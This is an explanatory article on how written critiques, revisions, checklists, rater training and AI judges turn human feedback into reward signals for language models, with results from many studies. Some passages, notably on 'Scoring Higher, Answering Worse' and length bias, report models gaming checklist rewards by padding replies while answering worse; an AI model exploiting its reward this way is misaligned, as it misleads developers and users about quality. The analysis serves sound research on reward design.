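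Bulian and colleagues found that raters detected more issues when they were given a critique to read, but warn that the critique also influenced them in other ways. Agreement in such a study is hard to interpret, because three raters who have read the same critique may report the same flaw without finding it independently.

The study also shows that a real flaw may not be worth correcting. The researchers asked the models for answers of three or four sentences, and completeness was among the lowest-scoring qualities. When they described the criteria in GPT-4's instructions, its average score for completeness rose from 2.72 to 2.97 out of 5, but its score for style fell from 4.33 to 4.10. Raters might all agree that a short answer leaves something out but disagree about whether a fuller one would be better.

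### What descriptions cost

Writing a good description of what is wrong with an output takes much longer than choosing between two outputs. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one piece of code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult reference manuals. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each critique would cost $25, compared with less than a dollar for a labelled pair. Code review is unusually demanding, so other descriptions should be cheaper. In one of Saunders and colleagues' experiments, contractors spent about 6.3 minutes on each summary and found an average of 0.74 flaws, or roughly one flaw every 8.5 minutes.

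Even after 50 minutes, contractors missed many of the inserted bugs. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked knowledge of a particular programming library, and some bugs were very hard to find.

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It only checked that the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT found this security flaw, but it also criticised the program for being unable to write to files, which the task did not require. Model critiques contained far more nitpicks and invented bugs than human ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced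 fewer of both than the model did alone, but more than people working without it.

A correct criticism can also be almost useless for judging an output's overall quality. For one randomly chosen summary in Saunders and colleagues' study, all five of the model's distinct critiques concerned the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and a contractor marked three of them as helpful. Raters would probably agree on this flaw nearly every time, but they would learn very little from it about whether the summary is good.

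Finding flaws takes the most work, so a developer can have one or two people write descriptions of them and ask several others to check those descriptions. The checkers should also see some flaws known to be real, such as inserted bugs, and some known to be false, to test whether they recognise real problems or accept whatever they read. This procedure fits the evidence better than comparing independent descriptions, because people often miss flaws that they would recognise if pointed out.

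## How do descriptions, corrections and checklists become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning requires a number for every output, and a comment such as "leaves out the ending" is not a number. Developers have four main ways to use such comments. They can revise the output and train the model to copy the revision, label the revision as better than the original, show the comment to whoever judges the output, or turn flaws into checklist questions and add up the answers.

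The medieval-kingdom summary from Saunders and colleagues' study shows how these routes differ. The model had to summarise the setting of a story about a king in the video game Minecraft. Its summary left out the video game and included unrequested descriptions of the king and the narrator. The revised summary adds "in the video game Minecraft" but keeps the descriptions of the characters.

### Copying the revised output

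Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, trained a model to copy revisions in four steps:

1. A language model summarises a Reddit post, and a person describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
2. The language model reads the post, the summary and the feedback, and writes five revisions.
3. The language model judges whether each revision incorporates the feedback, using five differently worded prompts. The developer keeps the revision with the highest average probability of "yes".
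4. The developer trains a model to make the chosen revisions more probable.

Training maximises the average of log π(x | c), where c is the post, x is the chosen revision and π(x | c) is the probability the model gives x. The researchers derive this objective from a target distribution in which a summary's probability is proportional to exp(bR), where R is the summary's quality and b sets how much quality counts. As b grows without limit, training reduces to copying the best of the sampled revisions.

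After training on 5,000 revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time (± 1.7). Training on human-written summaries gave 28.9% (± 1.7), so the two kinds of data were about equally useful. The researchers also trained a reward model on pairwise choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions. People preferred these picks to human-written summaries 50.8% of the time (± 1.9), although in a separate evaluation. Picking the best of 64 from the model that had written the initial summaries also beat every model trained only to imitate example summaries, so the pairwise choices probably contributed more than the written feedback.

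The chosen revisions fixed the shortcoming named in the feedback 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without feedback. More than 40% of the training examples therefore still had the flaw they were meant to correct. Current models presumably follow feedback more reliably than GPT-3 did.

Copying also teaches the model any flaw that the feedback did not mention. In the Minecraft example, the model would learn to name the video game, but also to describe characters when asked about a setting.

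People asked to describe the most important shortcoming still face the question that Ziegler and colleagues wanted to avoid, and those who choose different flaws will produce different training examples. Who writes the feedback may also matter. The researchers wrote it themselves for the earlier *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), and 100 pieces were enough to beat the model that wrote the initial summaries. With 100 pieces from hired workers, the 2023 version did worse than that model.

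### Preferring the correction to the original

A developer can instead treat the correction and the original as a preference pair. The reward model then minimises

−log σ(r(corrected) − r(original))

where σ is the Bradley-Terry probability used earlier. Nobody has to weigh one summary's flaws against another's, because the two texts are nearly the same. If the score were a simple sum over features of the text, everything the two versions share would cancel out. The Minecraft pair would teach the reward model that naming the video game is good, and nothing about the description of the characters. An unnoticed flaw does less harm here than in copying, but it also goes uncorrected.

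*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used preference pairs made from edited replies to train a model that edits replies. Three to five raters wrote feedback on each reply, and other people edited the reply to follow it. For 3,274 replies, the researchers had both a good edit and a bad one, in which the editor had followed their own opinion instead of the feedback. They made two pairs from each of these replies, with the good edit preferred to the bad edit in one and to the original in the other. They trained a reward model on the pairs, then used its scores to train the editing model by reinforcement learning.

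Before this step, the editing model returned about 30% of replies unchanged, even when the feedback described clear problems, but afterwards it no longer did so. The evidence that replies improved is weaker. On Arena Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares replies to difficult prompts, the score rose from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error. The good edits were also about 155 characters longer on average than the bad ones, so the reward model may have learned partly to favour length.

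Disagreement affects these labels in two ways. A "bad" edit may come from someone with a different but defensible view of what needed changing, in which case the pair favours the feedback writers' view over the editor's. As with HelpSteer's votes, the researchers kept only the three pieces of feedback whose overall verdicts agreed most, which may discard comments from the only rater who noticed a real problem.

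### Training a critic to inform the judge

A critic model writes comments on an output, and a person or AI judge reads them. The judge's rating or choice is the final label, which trains the reward model in the usual way.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to write critiques of code through the same steps used to train an ordinary assistant. Contractors rated critiques, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the ratings of overall quality. They then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases.

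Critics trained only on comparisons for code without inserted bugs performed much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that raters' lower agreement on those comparisons produced a worse reward model. This result is some of the most direct evidence that a labelling task with higher agreement can produce a better model, though the two sets of code differed in other ways.

To control how much the critic comments on, the researchers added a search step. The critic has to quote part of the code and comment on it. It writes four possible continuations, the reward model keeps the best two, and the process repeats for four rounds. From the 28 resulting critiques, the program picks the one with the highest value of

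reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages

A larger m produces longer critiques that are more thorough but less accurate. For the Minecraft summary, a critic with a low m might mention only the missing video game. With a higher m, it might also object to the description of the characters, and perhaps to something that is not a flaw.

The judge still has to decide how much each complaint matters, so this method does not remove the original trade-off. McAleese and colleagues do not know which value of m would produce the best labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant, but testing this was too expensive. They warn that a critic could also add its own consistent errors to the labels.

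### Adding up checklist answers

The most direct way to get a number is to ask yes-or-no questions and add up the answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the formula

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where c is 1 if the output meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is the criterion's weight. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

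The table applies these weights to an invented checklist for the Minecraft summary. The third version says only that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom.

| Question | Weight | Original | Revised | Short version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it mention the video game? | 1.0 | No | Yes | No |
| Does it mention the medieval kingdom? | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it leave out the characters? | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
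| Does it avoid false statements? | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.55** | **0.90** | **0.66** |

The checklist penalises the description of the characters only because someone thought to include a question about it.

In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, a language model used a reference answer to write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. The model in training wrote 16 replies per prompt, an AI judge scored them, and the training algorithm made the better-scoring replies more probable. One test used about 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 1,000 others for evaluation. The trained model scored 35.9% when the judge used model-written checklists, 31.7% when the judge compared each reply with a reference answer, and 23.9% when the judge had neither. Checklists written by people worked about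 as well as the model-written ones (34.8%).

The 35.9% came from a version in which the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score. This version did better overall than the fixed formula, which the researchers call more interpretable but sometimes brittle. However, it is less transparent, because we can't see how the judge weighted each checklist item.

A developer can also use checklist scores to choose the better and worse of several replies and train on those pairs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* did this with 130,000 instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on three benchmarks rose by 5.4% to 6.9% relative to their starting values.

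#### Rewards for each type and place of error

A single reward for a long output does not show which part was bad. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, first tested rewards for individual sentences, using a program that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Each sentence's reward was the score of the text before the sentence was added minus the score after. These rewards add up to the starting score minus the final score, so they reflect the same overall toxicity as a single reward at the end and add only information about where it occurred.

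Training GPT-2 with a reward for each sentence reduced toxicity more than training it with a single reward for the whole output. The most toxic of four outputs for each prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.192 before this training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards.

For longer answers to factual questions, workers marked irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each type of problem and added the three scores with explicit weights. These scores conflicted, and changing their weights changed how the language model behaved.

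#### Fitting the weights to rankings

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added a checklist to an ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Most of the φ values are an AI grader's estimates of the probability that a statement about the reply is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The OpenAI researchers wrote rules for ranking replies, generated good and bad examples with a language model, and fitted the weights so that the total reward put the examples in the right order. They needed human labels for only 518 replies, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

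The model trained with the rules scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, while a model trained on human safety labels scored 91.7. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so the human labels lowered the combined score. The rules can also correct a habit that raters share, which averaging their labels would preserve. In one experiment, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help people outside the US.

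The researchers assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy for what the model should refuse and how, so any disagreement has to be settled beforehand.

#### Where the questions come from

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracted yes-or-no questions from human feedback. A language model turned HelpSteer3's written comments into about 1.2 million judgements, such as "code readability: no". The researchers kept about 100,000, requiring that the other raters of the same reply had raised a similar point. They then trained a reward model to answer yes or no on whether a reply meets any given criterion, and used log P(yes) − log P(no) as the reward.

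This model chose the better reply on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data. To reach 83.6%, the researchers had to tell it which criterion best suited each part of the test. When it judged every part on accuracy, it scored 81.9%, still above the Bradley-Terry model, which suggests that the training itself helped.

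The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B against a version of the reward model that reasons before it answers. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on a newer version of Arena Hard from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training against the Bradley-Terry model. Some of the difference between the two trained versions may come from the extra reasoning.

Keeping only shared criteria reduces the influence of individual tastes, but it also leaves out flaws that only one rater noticed. The same problem arises in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), where several language models write checklists and another merges them, keeping only the items that appear in most of the checklists.

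OpenAI tried to preserve raters' disagreement in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked replies to value-sensitive prompts. They also rated possible criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, some of which conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context.

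A reply's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable total. Each weight is the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Averaging can hide disagreement. If half of the raters give a criterion 8 and half give it −8, its weight is zero, the same as if they all thought it didn't matter.

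Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare models, not to train them. In a follow-up study with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring reply in just over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs, but that average is easier to predict than one person's choice. A shorter version, with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, did about as well, but it favours the dominant views among the participants.

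### How the trade-off returns

In the Minecraft example, the revised summary scores 0.90 and the short version 0.66. If a developer swaps the weight for mentioning the video game with the weight for leaving out the characters, the two scores also swap, even though every checklist answer stays the same. Two raters who disagreed about which summary was better would now disagree about the weights.

The weights can also have unintended effects, because training favours whatever earns points most easily. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists with a weighted sum. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria from physicians, which covered whether the reply made the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user mentioned only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote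 more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

An AI judge scored both sets of criteria, but two AI judges that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model's medical replies, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. After similar training on creative writing, however, the same judges almost always preferred the trained model.

The paper attributes the medical result to summing points across criteria, which lets easy points make up for a missed critical one. It proposes grouping related criteria and awarding a group's weight only if the reply meets all of them. If a group has three criteria and a reply has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the first two, meeting the third raises the expected reward by only a quarter of the group's weight. The full method, which also lets a serious failure such as delaying urgent care cancel a group's points,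 raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

If the Minecraft checklist required both the kingdom and the video game before awarding points for either, the short version's original score would fall from 0.66 to 0.41. That seems reasonable if both facts are essential to the setting. But people may also disagree about which flaws an output cannot make up for elsewhere.

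### What explicit weights make possible

When raters choose between whole outputs, each gives the criteria their own weights and leaves no record of them. A weighted checklist applies the same weights to every output. The developer can publish these weights, and anyone who disagrees can dispute a particular one.

Developers can also change a weight without collecting new labels. One *CoVal* criterion is that the model should encourage a parent to express unconditional love for their child. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that people who object to it could reduce its weight or remove it, then see whether the ranking of models changes.

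Explicit scoring also lets developers look for bad incentives before training, so they can fix the checklist before a model learns to exploit it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made small edits to replies for 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

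Readable weights can still be wrong. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model being trained scored its own replies on a checklist and ranked them, and the researchers fitted the weights to those rankings. These weights describe that model's preferences, which may differ from what people want. The full checklist had 329 items, so inspecting it would also take some effort.

### Cost and information compared with a pairwise label

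Wu and colleagues provide the closest cost comparison, because the same workers did both tasks. Marking the errors in one answer and writing a corrected version took about six minutes and cost $1.65. Comparing four answers in all six possible pairs took as long and cost as much, or about 28 cents per pair. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes in an earlier project.

Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000, or roughly $6 per post, to collect a pairwise choice, a comment and a human-written summary for each of about 6,400 posts. The total also covered all their human evaluations.

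A choice between two outputs, like a yes-or-no answer, carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. A yes-or-no answer carries less if one answer is much more common. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, raters said yes to the completeness question 11.8% of the time, so each answer carried about half a bit. A checklist can therefore collect more information than a pairwise choice only because it asks several questions. Its answers also identify the flaw, which a reward model would otherwise have to infer from many pairs.

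Reusing a checklist lowers its cost the most, because it can score every new output the model writes for the same prompt, whereas a pairwise label covers only two particular outputs. The saving depends on an AI grader that can answer the checklist's questions. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time on average and the largest 94%.

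## Do training, discussion and AI raters help, and is agreement a sign of correctness?

Developers can also raise agreement without changing the question, by training raters, having them discuss difficult comparisons or using AI models as raters. But people and models can learn to agree on a wrong or arbitrary answer.

### How OpenAI trained its raters in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group.

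New raters then received paid training with feedback on their choices. During the main labelling, they wrote down how they understood each summary before reading the post, and the researchers showed them cases where they had disagreed with other raters. Raters could discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room, attend office hours and occasionally talk through a disagreement with a researcher on a video call.

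The researchers worried that raters' standards might shift over the months, so in most batches they included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model. A change in how often raters chose the human-written summaries would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check would not have caught a bias that raters had from the start.

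Hired raters agreed more than in 2019, but OpenAI had changed so many other things that it is unclear how much the training contributed. Collecting the training data also took thousands of hours from raters and a lot of the researchers' time.

This kind of training teaches raters to predict what the researchers would choose. It made the labels more correct in this project only because the researchers used their own judgement as the standard for a good summary.

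### Does discussion lead to better answers?

Stiennon's team agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them notice errors that one of them had missed. But agreement could also have risen because one researcher talked the others into a preference, or because people gave way to avoid an argument. The 95% figure also depends on which comparisons they chose to discuss.

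One of their examples shows what discussion can and cannot settle. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for a dress, because her mother left when she was 14 and she might cry in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A says that she is unsure whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B.

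The researchers point out that A is inaccurate, since the woman never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, while B is accurate but omits most of the post. A rater who had overlooked the inaccuracy would have good reason to switch if a colleague pointed it out. But raters who have all noticed it still have to decide whether one inaccuracy is worse than a large omission, and the post doesn't contain the answer.

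Experiments in psychology support both explanations of the 95%. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people solved a logic puzzle alone, but 75% of small groups solved it after discussion. The puzzle has a correct answer that one person can demonstrate to the others. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer, and they repeated that answer about a third of the time. If people conform when they can see the right answer, they may conform more readily when choosing between two acceptable summaries.

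Reviewing other people's labels raises the same problem. Agreement on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores rose after such a review, but a reviewer who can see the earlier score may simply accept it.

A developer could test discussion by recording each person's choice before and after it, then comparing both with the majority choice of people who didn't take part. Such a majority is stable enough to serve as a benchmark, since on one set of summaries OpenAI's researchers agreed with the majority of at least three raters 84% of the time, but with each other only 73% of the time. If discussion corrects slips, participants' later choices should match the outside majority more often. If it mainly produces conformity, participants will agree more with each other but no more with that majority.

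### Trained experts and outside raters

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared two groups of raters on 209 pairs of replies to questions on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was made up of highly educated staff with several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public. For each pair, raters could choose either reply or call a tie.

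The two groups gave the same answer on 70% of pairs and chose opposite replies on only 4.5%. On the other quarter or so, one group called a tie and the other had a preference. The researchers also report 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite choices after leaving out ties. These figures don't add up to 100%, so the remaining pairs presumably include some that one group called a tie. If so, the groups chose the same reply about 92% of the time when both had a preference.

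Training and education therefore seem to have affected whether raters saw a difference between replies more than which reply they preferred. The experts may have noticed flaws that others missed, or learned a company convention about what counts as a tie. The study had no independent correct answers, so it cannot show which group was right.

The researchers also had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, mostly ones on which the two groups had disagreed. It agreed with the experts on 64% of them and with the outside raters on 44%. The paper compares the 64% with the 70% agreement between the human groups and concludes that AI raters were less consistent with experts than people were. That comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because most of the pairs it judged were disputed. Its closer agreement with the experts may reflect shared tastes rather than greater accuracy.

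### How often AI raters agree

AI models can agree with each other much more often than people do. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students and six language models judged 300 pairs of replies in Chinese. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs, while any two models agreed on 90% to 96%, with an average of about 93%. Models and students agreed on about 83%, so a student was more likely to match a model than another student.

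The researchers conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences, but the students and models did different tasks. Each student made one choice and could call a tie. Each model scored both replies on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then scored them again in the opposite order. The researchers averaged these scores and counted the higher-scoring reply as the model's choice. Averaging removes some random error and makes exact ties less likely. The students would have had to score the replies in the same way to show how much of the difference comes from the procedure.

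The pairs may also have been fairly easy to judge. The replies came from 65 models, the largest with several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, so many pairs probably differed clearly in quality.

More recent models agree less often on closer comparisons. In *JudgeProfile*, the 21 AI judges made the same overall choice 74% of the time and matched the datasets' own labels only 66.5% of the time. The judges had different but stable priorities. *JudgeProfile* estimated how much weight each judge gave to 87 properties, and got nearly the same weights from different halves of a judge's data (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99). Between different judges, the weights had an average correlation of only 0.61. For example, one version of Google's Gemma model gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

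The researchers corrected part of the mismatch with the labels by keeping each judge's verdicts on individual properties and fitting new weights to the labels. This raised average agreement with held-out labels to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. But some of the datasets have conflicting standards, with longer replies tending to win in one and lose in another. Fitting a judge to a dataset's labels therefore teaches it that dataset's standard, which may not be the one the developer needs.

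### Why AI raters make the same mistakes

Two AI judges can agree often because they share a bias. Stiennon and colleagues tested a crude automatic judge that picks whichever summary a language model assigns a higher probability. When two models of different sizes compared summaries from the final system, they picked the same one 90% of the time but agreed with human raters only 47% to 48% of the time, which is no better than chance.

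Both models chose the shorter summary in about 70% of pairs, presumably because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. Human raters slightly preferred longer summaries.

Modern AI judges read and compare the outputs, but they can share subtler errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied judges that mark other models' answers as right or wrong. When a judge and the model it was assessing chose the same wrong answer, the judge marked that answer as correct. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, but they underestimated stronger models, since a judge may reject a correct answer it would have got wrong. The paper recommends checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

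*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper, faster models built for making decisions. Both kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, and language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. They also tended to give lower grades than people did. The paper lists several possible causes:

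- All the judges may read the criteria too literally.
- Human raters may follow conventions that nobody has written down.
- The models may have picked up similar assumptions from their training.
- The judges may be reluctant to give the highest grades.
- Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

The data could not separate these causes. The second and last would be partly problems with the human labels or the instructions, so disagreeing with people does not always mean the AI judges are wrong.

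Asking the same model several times helps very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between repeated verdicts, where 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for a MiniMax model on one benchmark. In the paper's model, the judge's chance of being right varies from one comparison to another, and it varies more when the correlation is higher. If a judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of three independent votes would be right 90% of the time. The paper's formula gives only 80.5% for a correlation of 0.7 and 80.0% for 0.95.

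Mixing models from different developers did not make errors independent either, at least when all the judges had the same instructions. Stronger judges were less biased, but even the MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the replies.

### People assisted by AI critics

A developer can leave the decision to people and use AI to point out possible flaws. In McAleese and colleagues' study of code review, people who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people who worked alone, but their critiques contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints.

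One reason may be that the researchers filled in the contractor's answer with CriticGPT's comments and let the contractor edit it. Contractors often deleted comments, but they also left many unchanged and added new ones less often. The combined critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own.

If two raters see the same critique, they may agree because they both believed it. Suppose each rater, working alone, chooses the better output 75% of the time. Now both see a critique that favours one output. They follow it 80% of the time and otherwise decide for themselves.

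| | No critique | Critique is right on 80% of pairs | Critique is right on 70% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater chooses the better output | 75% | 79% | 71% |
| Two raters agree | 63% | 87% | 86% |

Agreement rises by more than 20 points in both cases, but accuracy improves only if the critique is good enough. A developer who looked only at agreement could not tell whether accuracy had improved. To detect cases where it hadn't, the developer could give raters critiques from different models and see whether the raters still agree.

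### How raters came to prefer copied text in 2019

The copying result from OpenAI's 2019 study, by Ziegler and colleagues, is the clearest case in which raters agreed with each other but not with the researchers. Raters preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news.

Copying helped accuracy, since a sentence copied from the source usually stays true. The system trained on raters' choices mostly copied, and the researchers judged 26 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of its 30 news summaries accurate, compared with six out of 30 on each for the original GPT-2. The researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy, but their instructions did not mention copying.

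OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that raters rejected human-written summaries that the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Accuracy alone did not explain these rejections. The researchers suspected that raters were saving time with a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it."

The usual checks could have missed this. OpenAI hired raters from the same company to train the model and to evaluate it, so a model that exploited their shortcut would also do well in the evaluation. And if the trusted raters behind Scale AI's test comparisons also favoured copied text, a careful person who chose a better paraphrase might have failed the test.

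#### What the 2020 team found when it checked

Stiennon and colleagues later found that the raters may have been right about the news articles. Their own, better-trained raters also preferred the first three sentences, scoring them 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for the human-written summaries. Part of the difference was due to length, because the copied text was about 50% longer. After adjusting for length, its estimated score was 5.68, still slightly higher than that of the summaries.

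The researchers then looked at the 20 articles, out of 143, on which raters had scored the copied text at least three points higher than the human-written summary. In 13 of these, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article. These summaries were originally highlights on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable.

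The Reddit result is better evidence of a shortcut. Simple copying won 97% of comparisons on Reddit posts in 2019 but did poorly on them in the 2020 evaluations. The 2020 team had also removed very short human-written summaries, which were often poor, so better training may not explain the whole reversal.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a method gives the same result, and validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Agreement between raters measures reliability. Low agreement limits how valid individual labels can be, but raters may also agree only because they share the same bias.

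Comparing agreement within and between groups can show whether two groups apply different standards. Suppose a share p of one group and a share q of another would choose output A. Corrected for chance, agreement within the groups is the average of (2p − 1)² and of (2q − 1)² over all pairs, while agreement between them is the average of (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If agreement within the groups is κ₁ and κ₂, agreement between them can be at most

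√(κ₁ × κ₂)

It reaches this maximum when both groups favour the same outputs in the same proportions. The same limit holds for four options. The table gives the equivalent raw agreement.

| Groups | Agreement within each group | Maximum between groups | Observed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and AI models, Jin and colleagues | 78%; 93% | 85% | 83% |
| Raters and authors on story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues | 38%; 62% | 47% | 44% |
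| Raters and authors on Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | 46%; 61% | 52% | 38% |
| Raters and two models' probabilities, Stiennon and colleagues | 60%; 90% | 70% | 47% to 48% |

In the 2019 study, raters and researchers agreed on story continuations about as often as they could, given how inconsistent each group was. On summaries, their agreement was 14 points below that maximum, which supports the researchers' suspicion that raters were judging something else. The models that preferred short summaries fell even further below it. The students and AI models in Jin and colleagues' study came close to the maximum, so the models' high agreement there may mostly reflect less random error. These estimates are rough because the samples were small and the students could call ties.

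This comparison can show that two groups have different standards, but not which standard is right. Two groups that share a bias will also come close to the maximum. To test validity, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on raters' preferences. For summaries, the developer could check each statement against the original post, add known errors and see whether raters notice them, or test whether people who read only the summary can answer questions about the post.

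### Do stricter guidelines clarify the task or impose one group's taste?

The case for stricter guidelines is that raters need to know what the developer is asking. In 2019, nobody had told raters whether a copied sentence was as good as an accurate paraphrase, so they decided for themselves. A rule would have made the developer's intention clear and let others object to it.

The 2020 instructions contained some precise rules. For example, any statement that was not in the post limited a summary's accuracy score to 5 out of 7, however small the error. The instructions for comparing summaries were looser. They listed six qualities roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. But they gave no fixed rules for trading one off against another. Raters were expected to learn this through practice and feedback, which makes the standard they applied hard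 for anyone outside the project to examine.

The argument against stricter rules is that they can create agreement by ruling out reasonable choices. A rule that put essence before accuracy, or the reverse, could make the 4-to-3 vote on the wedding post unanimous, but that would not be evidence of which summary readers would find more useful.

The people who write and apply the rules may also differ from those who will use the system. Of the 21 raters who answered OpenAI's voluntary survey in 2020, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and none was 60 or older. Stiennon and colleagues thought a good summary was fairly easy to define. They argued that when people might disagree about the right behaviour for a task, researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate standard, and members of affected groups should help define good behaviour and work as raters.

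Rules about length, tone or how to balance two good qualities therefore need to be checked against the preferences of the people who will read the outputs. A developer could have some of those readers choose between outputs without seeing the guidelines, then compare their choices with labels made under the old and new rules. If a new rule makes raters agree more with each other but less with the readers, it probably reflects the developer's taste rather than the readers'.
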